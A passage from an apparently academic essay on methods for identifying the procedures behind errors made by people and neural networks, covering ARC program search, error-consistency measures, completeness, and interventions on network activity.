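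With less extreme weights the strategies differ, but the classification may depend on the items. Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, asked people to choose between pairs of immigrants, political candidates or climate policies. When the two options differed on every feature, their method classified 53.7% of people as using take the best and 29.8% as using a weighted sum. When some features could be the same for both options, the figures were 44.6% and 39.9%. People may have changed their strategy, or the method may have identified it better with the new pairs. A recovery test on both sets of items would help distinguish these explanations.

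### Searching for programs that reproduce errors on ARC puzzles

LeGris and colleagues published the largest recent search for candidate procedures in November 2026. They studied the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. A wrong answer is a whole grid, so it contains much more information than a wrong digit.

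As in the BUGGY work, the search starts from a correct program. A language model receives the program and one person's wrong answer, and proposes five edits that change at most two lines, five that change at most four, and five that change at most eight. The search then runs every edited program and keeps those that reproduce the person's answer. On grids of ten or more cells, the output may differ from that answer in up to two cells.

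The search reproduced 3,636 of 7,402 wrong attempts by people, or 49.1%. It found a median of two different programs for each distinct error it reproduced. LeGris and colleagues also tried every single-line change on half of the puzzles, more than 16 million programs. These reproduced 25.8% of the wrong attempts, compared with 52.5% for the language model's proposals on the same puzzles.

The 49.1% excludes some errors that the method was unlikely to explain. LeGris and colleagues removed answers within two cells of the correct one, which were probably misclicks, as well as blank grids and copies of the grids on display. These three kinds of error made up 15.6% of the distinct wrong answers. LeGris and colleagues also left out 31 puzzles for which they had no correct program.

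On half of the puzzles, the programs that LeGris and colleagues found for people's errors were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct programs, which suggests that people settle for simpler rules. But the method can't lengthen a program, because edits replace lines and a clean-up step deletes lines that no longer matter. To measure this bias, they ran the same search with the correct answer in place of the wrong one. The resulting programs were 5.2% shorter, so about 14 of the 19 percentage points come from the errors themselves. On the other half of the puzzles, the programs were 24.3% shorter for people's errors and 2.7% shorter in the control.

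This control measures the bias in program length, but it does not give a chance rate to compare with the 49.1%. Estimating that rate would require running the search on plausible wrong grids that nobody produced by following a rule. A random grid would almost never match, but a language model given the answer and 160 built-in functions might find a program for many orderly-looking grids. The single-line search alone tried about 23,600 working programs per puzzle.

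A program only had to reproduce the person's wrong answer to count as a match, so the example grids can serve as a partial check on whether the person used that rule. If people had inferred these rules from the examples, the programs should often give the right output for them. The program was right on at least one example for 22.6% of the reproduced attempts, and on every example for 1.7%. In the rest, the person either ignored the examples or was following some other rule.

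LeGris and colleagues also ran a recovery test with 148 errors they had created by editing correct programs. With up to three edits allowed, the search found a program for 99.3% of them. It recovered the exact program behind the error in only 62% to 65% of cases, depending on the number of edits. The other programs it found were different but gave the same wrong grid. Real errors are probably harder to recover, since 124 of the 148 artificial ones needed just one changed line, while the programs for people's errors averaged 2.84 edits.

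If two programs reproduce the same error, an investigator can distinguish between them using a new grid on which their outputs differ. People may have changed their minds by the time they see the new grid, but the investigator can test a network on it straight away, with the same examples.

The same search reproduced 51.5% to 62.8% of the errors made by two language models, one of them tested at three levels of reasoning effort. Models and people made similar types of errors, most often by using the wrong feature of an object to decide what to do with it, but they mostly struggled with different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's success rates and each model's was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. Similar totals for each type of error therefore don't show that two systems fail on the same items.

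### Similar errors and the same procedure

Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a common strategy. To explain why they are not sufficient, they compare two sorting methods. Quicksort picks one number, puts smaller numbers before it and larger ones after it, and then sorts each part the same way. Mergesort sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them. Their steps differ, but both methods always return the same sorted list.

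This example is a weaker objection to error comparison than it seems, because mergesort and quicksort make no errors when they finish. If both have to stop early, their results can differ. Given the list 4, 3, 2, 1, a mergesort that has only sorted each pair leaves 3, 4, 1, 2, while a quicksort that has only divided the list around its first number leaves 3, 2, 1, 4. Finished sorts can also differ if the list contains ties. When sorting people by age, mergesort normally keeps people of the same age in their original order, and quicksort often doesn't. Two procedures that agree on ordinary items may therefore give different results on unusual items, or when time or memory is limited.

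The general point still holds, since different programs can also make identical errors. The child who never reset the carry got answers that were 100 too large. A different program could add correctly and then add 100 whenever the units column produces a carry and there is a third column. The child's procedure and this program always give the same answers on sums of up to three digits. Four-digit sums would distinguish them, because the child's leftover carry would also affect the thousands, but someone could extend the program to cover those too. At best, a match on every item shows which answer the network gives to each input, and several procedures can produce those answers.

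Either program is enough to predict the network's errors on similar sums, but the investigator needs to know more about the steps to predict what happens on longer sums or after further training.

Two systems can use the same strategy without making similar errors. Geirhos and colleagues write that zero error consistency implies that two systems are not using the same strategy, but this is false if the errors come from slips instead of the strategy, as in the example of two networks with independent slips. It is also false if one of the systems makes no errors, because κ is then zero by definition. A safer claim is that two systems with the same faulty procedure will share the errors it causes, on items where slips and other faults are rare.

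In places, Geirhos and colleagues treat agreement as sufficient evidence on its own. They describe a κ above zero as "similar strategies", and conclude from the high agreement among vision networks that the networks use fairly similar strategies. But much of that agreement could arise because some items are harder than others for all the networks.

### Errors that no candidate explains

In the running example, the candidate predicted 60 of the network's 100 errors. The other 40 could be slips, the effects of a second procedure, or signs that the candidate is slightly wrong. Running the same items again helps to separate these, because errors that disappear are probably slips. Those that return with the same wrong answer still need an explanation, starting with whether they share a feature such as long numbers or misaligned digits.

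The share of errors a candidate explains means little without knowing how many are predictable at all. Fudenberg and colleagues define *completeness* as the improvement in prediction that a model achieves over a naive rule, divided by the largest possible improvement. For right/wrong marks and squared errors, with a constant error rate as the naive rule and equal accuracies, this becomes

completeness = κ² / ρ,

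where ρ is the κ between two runs of the network. A κ of 0.47 gives a completeness of 27% if ρ is 0.81, and 60% if ρ is 0.36. In the first case, most of the predictable variation is still unexplained and another candidate is worth looking for. In the second, most of what remains unexplained is due to slips.

A search's own limits can also leave errors unexplained. LeGris and colleagues point out that their edits replace lines but never add any, so the search probably misses errors in which people made the rule more complicated. Other errors may need more edits or may follow no coherent rule, so the unexplained half doesn't measure how random people are.

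The investigator can build a new candidate from the leftover errors, but it will fit those errors by construction, so it has to be tested on new items. The search that produced it also counts towards the number of candidates tried. Errors that the original candidate predicted but the network didn't make are more serious. There are 40 of these in the example, and adding a second procedure for the unexplained errors would not remove them. The investigator would have to narrow the candidate's scope or explain why the network sometimes avoids the fault.

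### Evidence from inside the network

Two programs that give the same answers to every problem can still compute different intermediate values, and an intervention on the network's activity can then distinguish them. In the program that never resets the carry, the extra 100 comes from a carry that the tens column has already used. If an investigator found this carry in the network's activity and removed it after the tens column, the extra 100 should disappear. The program that adds correctly and then adds 100 has no leftover carry to remove.

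Interventions also have selection effects. An investigator can try many layers, positions and directions in the network's activity, so the best result will again be partly due to luck. The same remedies apply, which are to run the final test on new items and, as a control, to repeat the search with randomly chosen parts of the network.

Descriptions of individual parts can be loose as well. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, one neuron is classified as favouring results that match the pattern 005 and results from 4 to 6. The ten numbers it promotes most strongly include 5, 005 and 05, but also 948, 891 and 349. If the list of possible heuristics is long enough, many neurons will roughly fit at least one. The description becomes more convincing if it correctly predicts that switching off the neurons for one heuristic should cause errors on the items where that heuristic matters and hardly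 any elsewhere.

Even a successful intervention may leave several candidates possible. In the quantity study, the interventions favoured the number and unit differences, but Sasaki and colleagues accept that their results don't uniquely identify the mechanism. Their case for heuristics is stronger because the same two differences also best predicted the model's preferences near the boundary.
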